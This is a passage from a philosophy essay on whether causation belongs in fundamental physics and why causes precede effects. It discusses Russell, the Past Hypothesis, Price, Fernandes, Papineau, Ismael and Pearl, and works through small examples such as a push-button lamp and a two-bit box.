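Other critics question Russell's description of physics. In *Causal Reasoning in Physics* (2014), the philosopher Mathias Frisch argues that physicists rely on causal assumptions when they apply their equations. When several telescopes record the same pattern of light from one direction, for example, astronomers conclude that there is a star there. The equations of electromagnetism alone would not justify this conclusion. Using them to trace the light back to its source would require knowing the state of the field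 over an enormous region, and the telescopes cover only a few small patches of it. The equations also allow for the possibility that there is no star and that waves from the distant past combined by chance to look like starlight.

Astronomers ignore that possibility because it would be an extraordinary coincidence. Frisch argues that they are treating the star as a common cause of what the telescopes record, and assuming that waves arriving from different directions are unrelated. An opponent can restate this assumption without mentioning causes, by saying that the incoming waves are uncorrelated. But causal models usually include an assumption of this kind, that the exogenous variables are independent. The astronomers' inference therefore works in the same way as an inference from a causal model, even if it is described without the word "cause".

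*Causation in Physics*, a recent book in a Cambridge series, also argues that experimental physicists depend on causal mastery of natural phenomena. Russell himself later wrote more favourably about causes. In a 1927 passage quoted in Ismael's overview, also called *Causation in a Physical World*, he says that physics has always aimed to discover "the causal skeleton of the world". Both points count against Russell's suggestion that causal thinking belongs only to the infancy of a science, but they do not show that causes appear in the fundamental laws. Engineers depend just as heavily on temperature, which does not appear in the equations for the motion of individual molecules.

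Another reply is that relativity contains a causal structure. Physicists often use that term for the arrangement of light cones, which determines which events a signal could connect. If two events are too far apart for light to travel between them in the time available, neither can affect the other. The arrangement of light cones is part of fundamental physics, and observers in relative motion agree about it.

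Light-cone structure is only a small part of what a causal model contains, however. As Eagle points out, light cones rule out some causal connections but do not imply that any others exist. A barometer's low reading and the drop in air pressure are both in the past light cone of a storm, and the arrangement of the cones doesn't show that only the pressure drop causes the storm. The three models of the neighbour and the convalescent man are also compatible with the same light cones. Each event has two cones, one on each side of it in time, and the geometry doesn't determine which contains its effects. An agent that preserved only this structure when it changed its world model would know which events were too far apart to affect each other, but not whether visits help.

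### No causes, derivative causes and useful fictions

Corry (2006), in *Causal Realism and the Laws of Nature*, notes that Field considers reconciling Russell with Cartwright the central problem in the metaphysics of causation. How hard this is depends on what we take Russell's arguments to show. People who call themselves sceptics about causation may mean that it does not exist, that it is not fundamental, or that talking about it is a useful fiction.

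Denying that causation exists is different from saying that it depends on an observer, because if nothing causes anything, there are no causal relations to depend on anyone. The conclusion that there is no causation would be the worst one for anyone who values helping. She would be like someone who wants ghosts to be happy, since the relation she cares about would be missing from every accurate model. But the arguments above don't support this conclusion. They show that no local event guarantees another and that the equations of motion don't single out causes, and both could be true in a world where gunshots kill people.

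Russell's arguments give much better support to the view that causation is real but not fundamental. Temperature is real in this way. A single molecule has a speed but no temperature, and a physicist who knew the motion of every molecule in a room could predict everything in it without mentioning temperature. Yet the temperature of the air depends on the average speed of its molecules, and it would be the same if nobody were there to measure it. People keep track of temperature because it is useful, but their choice to do so doesn't determine its value. So causation can be absent from the basic laws and still be independent of observers.

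The comparison with temperature has a weakness. We can calculate a gas's temperature from the motions of its molecules. Eagle thinks that we can't work out causes from the physics in the same way, because we also need to know what to assume about the surroundings. Philosophers disagree about where that extra information comes from. Some, such as Adam Elga, say that causal models work because many systems really are nearly isolated from their surroundings, which would be true whether or not anyone used the models. Peter Menzies said in 2007 that the information comes partly from what people regard as the normal course of events. On his view, two physically identical situations can differ in what causes what because the people describing them have different expectations. That would make causation depend on observers, but the dependence follows from Menzies's account of the missing information,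 not from the absence of causes in fundamental physics.

Eagle once favoured a view like Menzies's or Price's, but now prefers to treat causal talk as a useful fiction, though he does not mean that causal claims are false. He bases this on the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's view that a scientist can accept and use a theory about unobservable particles while believing only its claims about observable things. Eagle thinks that someone can similarly be guided by a causal model without believing that the causal relations in it exist. They believe that the model is right about physical matters, and they use it to decide what to hold fixed when they compare their options. In the admissions example, this means dividing applicants by department.

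Under fictionalism, observers have a role in choosing between causal models. Eagle requires a good model to help agents achieve what they value, at least in the long run, about as well as any available rival would. Two agents with different goals might therefore have good reason to use different models of the same situation. But he also requires a model to fit the observed frequencies and to agree with the results of any experiments that test it. The first two models of the neighbour and the convalescent man could not both meet these requirements, because sending the neighbour round on enough randomly chosen days would show which was wrong. On this view, the neighbour's wish to help would be partly a wish about a causal relation whose existence fictionalists neither assert nor deny, although they could still tell her whether to visit.

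## Physical explanations of why causes precede effects

Suppose someone holds a ticket for a lottery that was drawn yesterday and has not yet heard the result. It would be absurd for her to try to influence the draw now. The laws of motion do not explain why, since, as Russell pointed out, they work equally well in both directions of time. Some philosophers trace the direction of causation to another physical fact that has a direction, usually the rise of entropy. Others trace it to the agents who make decisions. *The Time-Asymmetry of Causation* favours agents, but several accounts now combine the two approaches, and one does not appeal to agents at all.

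### A low-entropy beginning

The philosophers David Albert and Barry Loewer start from the physics of heat. When gas has partly spread out from one corner of a box, a huge number of exact arrangements of its molecules, or microstates, would look the same. In the vast majority of them the gas will keep spreading, and Ludwig Boltzmann used this to explain why entropy rises. But Josef Loschmidt pointed out that the same reasoning works backwards. In the vast majority of these microstates, the gas was also more spread out a minute ago, when in fact it was less spread out.

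The usual remedy is to assume what Albert calls the Past Hypothesis, that the universe started in a state of extremely low entropy. If we count only the microstates that could have come from such a start, in nearly all of them the gas was more concentrated in the past and will be more dispersed in the future. The laws remain symmetrical in time, and the direction comes from the universe's initial state.

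In *A Deliberative Approach to Causation*, Fernandes describes a record, in Albert's sense, as a local state that gives reliable evidence about another time, whatever happened in between. To predict where a billiard ball will be in ten seconds, you need to know what might hit it on the way. But you can tell from a footprint that somebody walked along a beach without knowing what else happened in the meantime, provided that the sand was smooth beforehand. Albert traces assumptions like the one about the sand back to the Past Hypothesis. Since nothing similar constrains the end of the universe, there are records of the past but not of the future.

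The last step is to ask what would follow from a small change in the present. A decision is a small event in a brain, so Loewer keeps everything large enough to observe as it is and varies only the brain's microscopic state. When the neighbour decides after lunch whether to visit the convalescent man, her decision makes a large difference by evening to where she has been and how he feels. But the nurse's notes and the man's memories of breakfast are the same whichever way she decides, and given the Past Hypothesis they make it nearly certain that his morning was the same too. Loewer compares the possible histories to a tree with a single trunk in the past and many branches in the future.

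The Past Hypothesis is essential here. David Lewis hoped to explain the asymmetry by the many traces that each event leaves, which would make it much harder to alter the past to fit a changed present than to alter the future. But Adam Elga showed that altering the past is easy at the level of molecules, because a tiny change to the present can give it a completely different history, in which entropy was higher than it is now. Only something like the Past Hypothesis rules such histories out.

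### Objections to the tree

Price and Weslake report a counterexample by Mathias Frisch. Gas starts in either the left or the right chamber of a box, then spreads evenly through both. A microstate that came from the left may now differ only slightly from one that came from the right. A tiny change in the present would then go with a large change in the past, so possible histories would branch toward the past as well as the future. The example requires that no record survives of where the gas began, but many past events have left no record, and nobody thinks we have more influence over those events than over recorded ones.

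They also doubt that a statistical fact about large collections of molecules can explain causal judgements about small things. When a photon is between two polarising filters, physicists assume its state depends on the filter it has already passed through, not on the one ahead. The rise of entropy does not obviously explain this assumption.

Their main objection is that the Past Hypothesis would not make it absurd to act for the sake of the past. Suppose God announced that the universe must end, fifteen billion years from now, in a state as special as the one it began in. If a constraint on the distant past stops us from influencing yesterday, this constraint on the distant future should stop us from influencing tomorrow, yet nobody would stop making plans.

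A constraint on the near future might give people influence over the past. Imagine a man who knows that he will meet Death at noon, in either Aleppo or Damascus, and that Death is already on the road to the city where they will meet. By choosing whether to board a plane, he seems to settle which road Death took earlier. Price and Weslake argue that the Past Hypothesis should give us similar powers. If lifting a finger now implies that a few atoms were in different places billions of years ago, that difference could have led to large changes elsewhere in the present.

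This is a good argument against relying on the Past Hypothesis alone, but God's announcement would not give anyone records of tomorrow. If a chart already showed the man's mood this evening as reliably as the nurse's notes show his mood this morning, the neighbour would have little reason to visit him to improve his evening. Records may therefore matter more than the distant constraint that makes them possible. Albert and Loewer would still have to explain why records matter to someone making a decision.

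Price and Weslake try to explain why causes precede effects by looking at how people decide. Suppose someone finds a medallion on a beach and has reason to believe that if it is inscribed "CG 1753", Captain Greybeard's remains lie there. A small detail of the present would then indicate something important about the past, but nobody could bring the captain's bones to the beach by engraving the medallion. People deliberate just before they act, which disturbs what their acts would otherwise reveal about the past, and nothing similar comes between their acts and what follows. Price and Weslake say that the Past Hypothesis may explain why there are creatures who deliberate before they act, but that it is no more part of the meaning of "cause" than of "left" and "right".

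### Price and Ismael on the practical arrow

Jenann Ismael gives physics a larger role. She calls the sense that we can affect the future but not the past "the practical arrow", and in the passages Price quotes she derives it from the rise of entropy. On her account, our actions will leave traces in the future, just as past events have left traces in the present, and an intelligent agent chooses its actions with those future traces in mind.

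Price first distinguishes agents from observers who are merely part of the world they observe. He borrows the angels from Wim Wenders's film *Wings of Desire* and imagines each one sitting on a Berliner's shoulder, predicting what she will do. The angel's presence may affect her enough to upset its predictions, so it has to take account of itself. But it has no desires and makes no decisions, so it has no sense of controlling her future. Price thinks Ismael already assumes this distinction without stating it.

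Price gives an example in which choosing a certain kind of doughnut is a sign of a Berlin childhood. An angel who hopes that a woman grew up in Berlin can sensibly hope that she will choose one. But it would make no sense for the woman to choose it in order to have grown up there, even if she has forgotten where she grew up. The physical correlation between doughnuts and childhoods is the same in both cases, which is why Price thinks that our inability to affect the past also depends on our orientation in time. His example shows that an explanation of this inability has to account for deciding, but it leaves open whether physics can explain the orientation too.

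### What a decision is evidence for

Fernandes offers such an explanation. On her account, A causes B exactly when an agent's decision to bring about A for the sake of B would be good evidence of B, provided that the agent deliberates properly. This requires that

- deciding on an option is good evidence that the option will come about,
- the agent's evidence leaves open which option she will choose, and
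- her evidence also leaves open whether B is the case.

Fernandes states these conditions without mentioning causes, and bases them on the purpose of deliberation, which is to settle what one will do so that one can plan further.

The third condition prevents causes from running backwards. For example, it prevents Tamsin's taking her umbrella from counting as a cause of rain, even though she usually takes it when she sees rain and her decision to take it is therefore normally evidence of rain. If she has seen the rain, her evidence already settles whether it is raining, and she cannot properly take the umbrella in order to make it rain. If she has not looked outside, her decision has no connection with the weather and is not evidence of rain. Her decision can still be evidence that she will stay dry, because nothing she knows beforehand settles that.

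Fernandes treats less obvious cases in the same way. Suppose a gene causes cancer and also makes people want to smoke. A woman's desire to smoke already gives her evidence that she has the gene, so she learns nothing more from her decision. The same reasoning applies to the Berliner, whose craving for the doughnut gives her as much evidence about her childhood as her choice would. People do not always notice their desires, but Fernandes replies that available evidence counts even if they do not notice it. This standard is demanding, because people whose desires gave them enough evidence to settle what they would choose could never deliberate properly. She thinks desires seldom give that much evidence, because people can reflect on them before acting.

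Fernandes still has to explain why people deliberate before they decide and not afterwards. People can't deliberate about a decision they remember making, and they remember the past but not the future. Memories are records, so Fernandes can use Albert's explanation of records to trace the order of deliberation, and therefore the direction of causation, back to the Past Hypothesis. This fills the gap in Albert and Loewer's account by showing why records matter to someone deciding.

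Fernandes also denies that any of this depends on the agent's point of view. If Tamsin's flatmate Tod learns that she has decided to take her umbrella, he too has evidence that she will stay dry. If he knows that she decided without looking outside, he has no more evidence of rain than she does. For events that nobody could decide on, such as those in the early universe, Fernandes imagines an agent with no physical effects who deliberates in the same order as we do. She allows that in a simple world without our world's asymmetries, there may be no reason to imagine the agent facing one way in time instead of the other.

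### Direction from independent influences

Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, starts by asking what causation must be like if researchers can discover it from statistics. Suppose a survey finds that anxiety and body weight are uncorrelated, but that each is correlated with blood pressure. If there is no hidden common cause, researchers will conclude that anxiety and weight both affect blood pressure, without needing to know which came first. If blood pressure affected both, anxiety and weight would normally be correlated with each other.

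Papineau writes the relations between weight W, anxiety A and blood pressure H as

W = e_W, A = e_A, H = aW + bA + e_H.

The e terms are exogenous, and contain enough microscopic detail to make the equations deterministic. The system is recursive, which means that each variable depends only on variables earlier in the list and on its own e term. But algebra allows us to put the variables in another order. If a and b are both 1, the same facts satisfy

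H = f_H, W = H + f_W, A = H + f_A,

where f_H = e_W + e_A + e_H, f_W = −e_A − e_H and f_A = −e_W − e_H. Blood pressure now looks like the cause of the other two. The difference lies in the exogenous terms. If the e terms are independent of one another, the f terms are not, since a high value of e_A raises f_H and lowers f_W.

Papineau turns this difference into a definition. X causes Y if and only if X is an ancestor of Y in a recursive system of deterministic laws whose exogenous terms, which represent outside influences, are all probabilistically independent of one another. The direction of causation comes from the order of variables that makes these terms independent. This is a fact about laws and probabilities that could hold in a world without agents. The definition does not mention interventions or time.

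Papineau thinks that theories based on action get the order of explanation wrong. When parents choose an expensive school, their wealth affects both their choice and their child's exam results. Their choice is therefore not an intervention in Woodward's sense, and the overall correlation between schools and results exaggerates how much the school will help the child. The parents need to group families by wealth and take the kind of average that Cartwright's rule gives. In simple cases, this average is the probability that their choice will make the difference to the outcome. This gives Papineau an answer to people who ask why anyone should care about causes as he defines them.

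However, independence does not always pick out a single order. If the e terms have normal distributions with a variance of 1, the following system also fits the statistics perfectly:

H = g_H, W = H/3 + g_W, A = (H − W)/2 + g_A.

The last system's exogenous terms are independent, with variances of 3, 2/3 and 1/2, yet it makes blood pressure a cause of weight and anxiety. Weight and anxiety are uncorrelated only because weight also affects anxiety by exactly the amount needed to cancel the correlation their common cause would produce. Papineau acknowledges that people can contrive such systems, and proposes to exclude them because they are not genuinely lawlike, cannot be extended to include further variables, or mix up the microscopic and the macroscopic. This system does look artificial, since g_A equals half the difference between e_A and e_H and so combines separate influences on anxiety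 and blood pressure. But the extra requirements help determine the causal direction, and he defends them in detail only in a forthcoming book.

The definition also leaves open why causes usually come first. Papineau notes that physicists explain the rise of entropy in a very similar way, by combining deterministic equations with independent initial microscopic conditions. If the same independence underlies both, causation and entropy would point the same way in time. He infers that causation is essentially macroscopic. Small things can have causes and effects alongside large ones, but a purely microscopic description would leave causation out. He could therefore accept that nothing about the photon between its filters, described on its own, gives causation a direction.

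### A machine that learns what its actions do

Milburn, Shrapnel and Evans (2023), in *Physical Grounds for Causal Perspectivalism*, bring agents back into the explanation by describing the simplest machine that could count as an agent. It has sensors, actuators and a part that learns. A sensor normally stays in a low-energy state until something outside does work on it. An actuator is held in a high-energy state, like a wound spring, and does work on the outside world when the machine releases it.

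In their main example, the machine fires particles at a small hill. Slow particles come back, but fast ones go over the top and take their energy with them. At first the machine fires both equally often. Each time a particle fails to return, feedback multiplies the chance of firing a fast one by 1 − λ, where λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the learning speed. If λ is 0.1, the chance falls from 0.5 to about 0.17 after ten losses and 0.02 after thirty. The machine adapts to the fact that slow particles return and fast ones don't, even though it has no concept of a hill.

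A machine must give off heat to learn. One that learns to sort pictures of sheep and goats starts by guessing and ends up sorting almost all of them correctly. Its output has become more orderly, so the heat it gives off must have increased the entropy of its surroundings. For a simple artificial neuron, Milburn and colleagues calculate that the average change in energy at each step of training is proportional to the change in the average error, and they conclude that a machine makes the fewest errors when it wastes the least power. Thermal noise prevents it from ever eliminating errors completely.

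The difference between sensors and actuators also gives the machine a direction in time. It can act only towards the future, where entropy is higher, and can learn only about the past, where entropy was lower. In an earlier version of the work, *Physical grounds for causal perspectivalism*, Milburn and Shrapnel (2020) showed that reversing time in their equations turns sensors into actuators and vice versa. They inferred that the machine's direction must match the direction in which entropy increases in its surroundings. If so, the sensors of a time-reversed visitor to our part of the universe would presumably stop working as sensors, which is a more serious problem than failed plans.

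Milburn and colleagues nevertheless see their model as support for Price. They say that causal relations are the internal settings of the learning machine, and suggest that machines with the same hardware and environment share them. The model doesn't require so strong a conclusion. Noise can leave a machine with the wrong settings. They are wrong because they don't match how particles behave at the hill, which turns back slow particles whether or not any machine has learned this. It seems more natural to say that the settings represent a causal relation. Hardware limits what a machine can represent, since one that fired only slow particles would never learn that fast ones escape. Milburn and Shrapnel also concede, after a comment from Price, that their machine is too simple to explain what it is to control one's actions.

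*Is quantum mechanics merely a theory for us?* (Evans 2025) develops the point about hardware. Woodward's tests check whether the relation between two variables stays stable under interventions, but somebody must first decide how finely to divide the world into variables. Evans argues that an agent's body and instruments largely determine this level of detail, or coarse-graining. He extends the argument to decoherence, the process that makes a quantum object appear to have definite properties when it interacts with its surroundings. Which properties become definite depends on where one draws the line between the object and its surroundings, and Evans thinks the agent's constitution determines this too. Humans share a way of drawing the line because they have similar bodies and tools, but he leaves open whether artificial systems would share it. His argument affects which variables an agent's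 causal arrows connect. He relies on Price's claim that the direction of the arrows reflects the agent's orientation in time.

### Whether local agents share a direction

Albert, Loewer and Papineau all make the direction of causation a feature of the environment. The Past Hypothesis would be true, and outside influences would be independent, even if no agents had ever existed. Fernandes mentions agents in her definition, but she bases the direction on evidence that is the same for everyone and on an asymmetry of records that the environment supplies. So on her account too, all agents in the same environment share the same direction of causation.

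Price and Weslake think the direction of causation comes from the agents. Agents who evolved in the same surroundings will still agree about it, because the same physical conditions made them all deliberate before they act. Milburn and Shrapnel's model gives a reason to expect even agents with very different origins to agree, since sensors and actuators work only when they are aligned with the local increase in entropy. On any of these accounts, an agent that adopts a better model of the world but stays in the same surroundings can expect its causal arrows to keep their direction.

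If entropy neither rose nor fell in the region beyond Price's two wormholes, the accounts would disagree about the direction of causation there. Causation would have no direction on Albert and Loewer's explanation, and probably none on Papineau's, whereas Price could let the direction depend on the visitor. But any visitor would have to bring its own supply of energy, because Milburn and Shrapnel's machine cannot work when it is at the same temperature as its surroundings.

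## Dependence on a frame of reference and dependence on a mind

Causation need not depend on the mind, even if Price is right that agents facing opposite ways in time would disagree about which of two events caused the other, and that neither would be mistaken. People in relative motion disagree about which events happen at the same time, but few conclude from this that time is a product of the mind. Ismael (2015), in *How do causes depend on us?*, grants that Price's agents are physically possible and asks what kind of dependence on us they would reveal.

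### Three ways for a concept to depend on its users

Ultrasound is sound with a frequency above about 20,000 hertz. People single out that frequency only because it is near the upper limit of human hearing. But whether a sound is ultrasound depends only on its frequency, so a sound that bats can hear is still ultrasound. Ismael calls this pragmatic dependence, meaning that facts about human beings explain why we pick out one relation among many equally real ones, but are not part of what makes a claim about that relation true.

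In a second kind of dependence, a sentence's truth is relative to something it doesn't mention. "It is raining" can be true in Bergen and false in Cairo at the same moment, although it names no place. The third kind is similar, except that a word in the sentence, such as "here" or "us", marks the dependence. Price's comparison with foreigners would put causation in the second or third group, while Ismael puts it in the first.

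She argues that the reversed agents do not establish what Price needs. They use the word "cause" for whatever relation guides their planning. A cause may be whatever plays that role for a given creature, so that the word refers to different relations for different kinds of agent. Or it may be whatever plays that role for us, in which case the reversed agents use the word for a different concept.

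Ismael compares this with a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. On a planet called Twin Earth, the lakes and taps contain a compound, XYZ, that looks and tastes like water and has all its uses. Nearly everyone who considers the case says XYZ is not water, whatever the inhabitants call it. They don't say that "water" refers to different things in different places, as "nearby" does.

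Ismael asked students, and friends outside philosophy, how they would describe the reversed agents, to see whether "cause" is like "water" or like "nearby". They disagreed, and most had no strong opinion. She infers that ordinary usage does not cover the case. Anyone who can use the word "foreigner" knows that Americans become foreigners when they fly to China. But people can use "cause" without suspecting that its direction depends on anything about them, and they would not know what to make of a headline about creatures whose effects precede their causes. If we had to talk to such creatures, we might start relativising the word, but that would change the concept.

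However, if the divided answers mean that usage doesn't cover reversed agents, then usage doesn't establish that "cause" refers only to our relation either. The comparison with water is also imperfect, because a chemist could tell water from XYZ, whereas we and the reversed agents may be looking at the same two events under the same laws. Neither difficulty undermines Ismael's point that the possibility of reversed agents does not show that causal claims are partly about the people who make them. Research into what causes malaria can be wholly about malaria, even if we study causes rather than some other relation because we are agents.

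### Simultaneity

Ismael regards these questions about meaning as peripheral. She proposes that the direction of causation is frame-dependent, meaning it has a definite value only relative to a frame of reference. She models this on simultaneity in relativity.

Suppose two lamps 300 metres apart flash at the same moment, according to clocks on a station platform. In the frame of a train passing at 60% of the speed of light, the flashes are 375 metres apart and one comes 0.75 microseconds before the other. Light travels 225 metres in that time, and

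375² − 225² = 300² − 0².

This difference of squares is the same in every frame that moves at a steady velocity, and the Lorentz transformation converts the distances and times of one frame into those of another. Nobody has to be on the train, since a row of clocks could take the measurements.

A frame-dependent account needs a description of the structure that all frames share and a rule for deriving each frame's description from it. Ismael adds that the frame itself must be describable in terms of the shared structure. A train's velocity meets this condition, but a cultivated Parisian's outlook would not.

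By contrast, she thinks that little would remain of the value of a dollar or the beauty of a rainbow without the human practices around them. Creatures with different practices would have almost nothing to discuss with us about either. Both depend on minds, or at least on a shared way of life, and she places causation somewhere between them and spatial perspective. The difference matters for value translation because a rule can convert between two world models' descriptions of the same events from different frames without loss, but no formula can convert one people's idea of beauty into another's.

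### Pearl on the inside and outside of a model

Ismael turns to Judea Pearl for the two things her account needs. In *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect*, a 1996 public lecture that forms the epilogue to his book *Causality*, Pearl (2009) answers Russell's point that physical equations have no direction. He says that when we compare "A causes B" with "B causes A", we consider two altered sets of equations, one without the equation for A and the other without the equation for B, rather than a single set.

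Russell might object that there is only one world and one complete set of equations. Pearl accepts this: "If you wish to include the entire universe in the model, causality disappears". This is because an intervention comes from outside the system, and nothing is outside the universe. Scientists rarely face the problem, because they treat one part of the universe as the system and the rest as background. In Pearl's view, this division creates the direction of cause and effect.

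Pearl illustrates the point with Descartes's drawing of a hand and an eye. If we take the system to be the object in view, the hand's movement changes the angle of a light ray. If we take it to be the brain, the ray makes the hand move. The example proves less than Pearl suggests, because these are two links in a loop. The hand moves, the light changes, and then the hand moves again, so each link runs forwards in time. The boundary we draw determines which link we study, but it doesn't change the direction of either link.

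The exogenous variables in a causal model are those whose values are set outside the model. *Causes and Explanations*, a paper on structural models, lets the modeller choose which variables these are. In its example of a fire, making the dryness of the wood exogenous puts it beyond the modeller's control, much like one of Price's fixtures. To see whether this choice can reverse the direction of a single causal link, we need a simpler system than a hand and an eye.

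### Three bits

Consider a lamp with a push-button. Let t0 be 1 if the lamp is on at some early time and 0 if it is off, let t1 record the same thing at a later time, and let c be 1 if someone presses the button once in between. The lamp changes exactly when someone presses the button, so

c + t0 + t1 = 0 (mod 2),

which means that the sum is always even. Of the eight possible combinations, the law permits four.

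| Lamp earlier (t0) | Button (c) | Lamp later (t1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Starting from the first row, if c were 1 and we held t0 at 0, the only permitted row would be the second, so t1 would change from 0 to 1. If we held t1 at 0 instead, the only permitted row would be the last, so t0 would change from 0 to 1. From any starting row, flipping c flips t1 when t0 is fixed and flips t0 when t1 is fixed.

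In arithmetic modulo 2, subtracting is the same as adding, so we can write the law as t1 = t0 + c or as t0 = t1 + c. These equations have different arrows when we read them as causal models. In the first, pressing the button affects whether the lamp is on afterwards, while in the second it affects whether the lamp was on before.

The example meets both of Ismael's requirements. The four permitted rows are common to both frames, a frame is a choice of which variables to take as given, and the rule is to solve the law for the remaining variable. No agent appears in either model. Someone who uses the first model can work out the arrows of the second, much as a passenger can work out the times measured on the platform. *Causation in a physical world*, Ismael's later survey, similarly says of causal models in general that whether one variable causes another is a factual question once we have specified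 the variables and the context, but is not well defined until then.

However, we can also write the law as c = t0 + t1, taking both states of the lamp as exogenous and letting them determine the button. That makes three ways to choose what to take as given, but there are only two directions in time. A direction in time selects one of the models only if we have already decided that the button is the variable someone sets from outside.

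The lamp also illustrates Pearl's point about modelling the whole universe. Suppose we add the person who presses the button, and suppose she presses it exactly when she finds the lamp on, so that c = t0. Only two histories are now possible. Either the lamp is off and she leaves it alone, or it is on and she turns it off.

If she pressed the button while the lamp was off, the lamp would come on, but nobody could learn this from the two histories. A lamp whose button can only switch it off would produce the same histories, yet it would stay dark after that press. To predict the effect of the press, we have to know that her habit and the lamp's wiring are separate mechanisms, so that we can suspend the habit and keep the wiring.

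### Why a direction in time is not enough

Ismael admits that physical laws and a choice of time direction are not enough to yield causal models. By contrast, we need only mark a point on a map to find out what is nearby. She notes that philosophers still disagree about what else causal models need, but she thinks Pearl's choice of exogenous variables, "perhaps" with some auxiliary structure, supplies it.

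The auxiliary structure is essential. One of Pearl's examples is a circuit in which a first component doubles its input and a second adds 1, so that Y = 2X and Z = Y + 1. If X is 3, then Y is 6 and Z is 7. An intervention that sets Y to 0 changes Z to 1. Replacing the second equation with Z = 2X + 1 gives a model with the same solutions and the same exogenous variable, X. But in this model, setting Y to 0 while X is 3 leaves Z at 7.

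Pearl says that a causal model needs a division between inside and outside, and that each of its equations must also stand for an independent mechanism. Rearranging the equations algebraically can preserve their solutions but lose the information about which equation an intervention replaces.

Ismael's *Causal Content and Global Laws* treats such mechanisms as fundamental. A single equation could give a washing machine's final state from its initial state, which would be enough to predict what the machine will do, but a mechanic needs to know how each part would behave if it were disconnected from the rest. In the assembled machine, the parts restrict one another's movements, so the equation for the whole omits much of what they could do separately. Similarly, if the laws ensure that quantity A is always k times quantity B, no history the laws allow shows whether a later event depends on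 A, on B, or on an earlier cause of both. Ismael concludes that Russell went wrong by starting with the law for the entire universe, when physicists build that law from rules for the universe's components.

Ismael considers the objection that physics already contains the missing information. If a theory allows its components to be arranged in any way, then for every local intervention there is some possible universe in which the change occurs, and the theory implies what follows. She replies that we know which universes are possible only because we understand the components. That seems right about how people learn physics, but it does little to answer the objection. The equation for our own universe lacks the information, but the theory contains it, so someone who accepts mechanisms need not add anything to physics.

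The frame-dependent account also works for Pearl's circuit once we include mechanisms. One component links X with Y and another links Y with Z, and neither link needs an intrinsic direction. If we take X as given, the first component fixes Y and the second then fixes Z. If we take Z as given instead, the arrows run the other way. The altered circuit links Z with X rather than with Y, so two agents who disagreed about which circuit they had would be disagreeing about the world, and changing frames would not resolve their disagreement.

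### Whether the frames are equally good

Nothing in the lamp's law favours one frame, but something in its surroundings might. In *Reflections on the Asymmetry of Causation*, Ismael returns to Pearl's view that direction comes entirely from the choice of exogenous variables, and calls it "incomplete in a way that is misleading". This view leaves out the asymmetry of records.

Suppose a photograph on the table shows whether the lamp was on at the earlier time. If we hold the photograph fixed, t0 can't change, so flipping c has to flip t1. An agent who wanted to hold t1 fixed would have to suppose that the photograph was different too.

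This does not make the direction part of the law. The ground is the sensible frame for a railway timetable, but the laws of motion do not favour it. Ismael compares agents to a turbine that turns with the current because its builders put it there to exploit that current. She rejects what she calls glib perspectivalism, on which the direction is like the tint of rose-coloured glasses. She favours a thoughtful kind, on which our viewpoint lets us see a pattern that is really there.

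Statistics might also favour one frame. *Flagpoles anyone?* (Woodward 2022) discusses machine-learning methods that infer causal direction from observational data, using assumptions about independence and invariance. Suppose the lamp is on beforehand 90% of the time, and someone presses the button 20% of the time, whether or not the lamp is on. The exogenous variables of the forward model, t0 and c, are then independent. Those of the backward model, t1 and c, are dependent, because the chance that someone pressed the button is about 3% if the lamp is on afterwards and about 69% if it is off. A model that treats the two states of the lamp, t0 and t1, as exogenous fails the same test.

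But suppose people's habits change, so that the lamp is on beforehand half the time and someone presses the button on half of all occasions, again independently. All four rows of the table become equally likely, every pair of variables is independent, and the test no longer favours any frame. It would be strange to conclude that pressing the button had stopped affecting the lamp's later state in particular. Elliott and Lange, replying to Woodward, argue that any connection between statistical independence and causal direction is contingent at best. The example supports their claim, at least if we consider the lamp apart from its surroundings. Independence can still be good evidence of causal direction, even though causal direction does not consist in it.

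Some quantum systems resemble the lamp with even odds. *A time-reversible quantum causal model* (2019) considers processes that leave a state of maximum uncertainty unchanged, and finds that observers can learn nothing about the direction of influence in these processes without intervening. The paper contrasts this with the classical case and concludes that researchers can build quantum causal models without choosing a direction in advance.

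Price imagines agents who act on a virtual environment in which entropy runs opposite to their own, to show that the direction of causation follows agents and not the entropy around them. A player of such a game would see shards gather into vases. She would press a button and watch for the result later in her own time, which is earlier by the standards of the world on the screen. Her frame therefore comes from her and not from the events she sees. But the machine that runs the game gives off heat and stores records in the same direction in time as she does, so the example separates her orientation from that of the world on the screen, but not from that of the physical world she acts on.

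## How available actions and chosen variables change causal structure

Agents with the same orientation in time can still arrive at different causal models, because they may have different actions available or describe the world in different variables. Menzies and Price held in 1993 that differences in what agents can do leave causal judgements unchanged. One way to test this is to work out how much an agent must know about a system to predict the results of its own actions, then see whether this changes when the agent is given more actions.

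### Minimal states

A minimal state is the least information about the past that still gives the best prediction of the future. For a system that nobody acts on, two pasts belong to the same state if they give the same probabilities for all later observations. Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, extend the idea to systems with inputs. A past is then a record of inputs as well as outputs, and two pasts h and h′ are equivalent when

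P(later outputs | later inputs, h) = P(later outputs | later inputs, h′)

for every sequence of later inputs. If the inputs are an agent's actions and the outputs are its observations, each class of equivalent pasts is one state of the system as far as that agent is concerned.

Barnett and Crutchfield call these classes causal states, although the definition contains only conditional probabilities. They prove that the causal states predict later outputs as well as the entire past does. In any other set that predicts equally well, each state lies inside a single causal state (apart from cases with probability zero), so the causal states are the only smallest set. Two agents that predict the same system as well as possible and store nothing unnecessary will therefore divide its pasts in the same way if they have the same inputs and outputs.

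How an agent uses its inputs also matters. One of Barnett and Crutchfield's examples is a device that outputs 1 only if the current input and the previous one are both 0. Its two states record the last input. If someone feeds it nothing but 1s, it stays in one state and outputs 0 forever. If they choose the inputs by flipping a fair coin, the device spends half its time in each state and stores one bit. An agent with fixed habits might never find out that the device has a memory.

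### Two bits and a swap

Suppose a box holds two bits, p and q, each set by a separate toss of a fair coin, and displays only p. An agent that can only wait will always see the same digit, so it needs two states, one for each value of p. If the agent also has a button that swaps the bits, the display shows the original p after an even number of swaps and the original q after an odd number. The agent then needs four states, one for each combination of displayed and hidden values.

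| p | q | Display if the agent waits | Display if the agent swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Without the button, the last column is irrelevant, so the first two rows describe the same state, as do the last two. Strictly, an agent that has the button but has never pressed it is not yet in any of the four states, because it knows p but gives q even odds. This adds two more classes of pasts, which the agent leaves permanently when it first presses the button.

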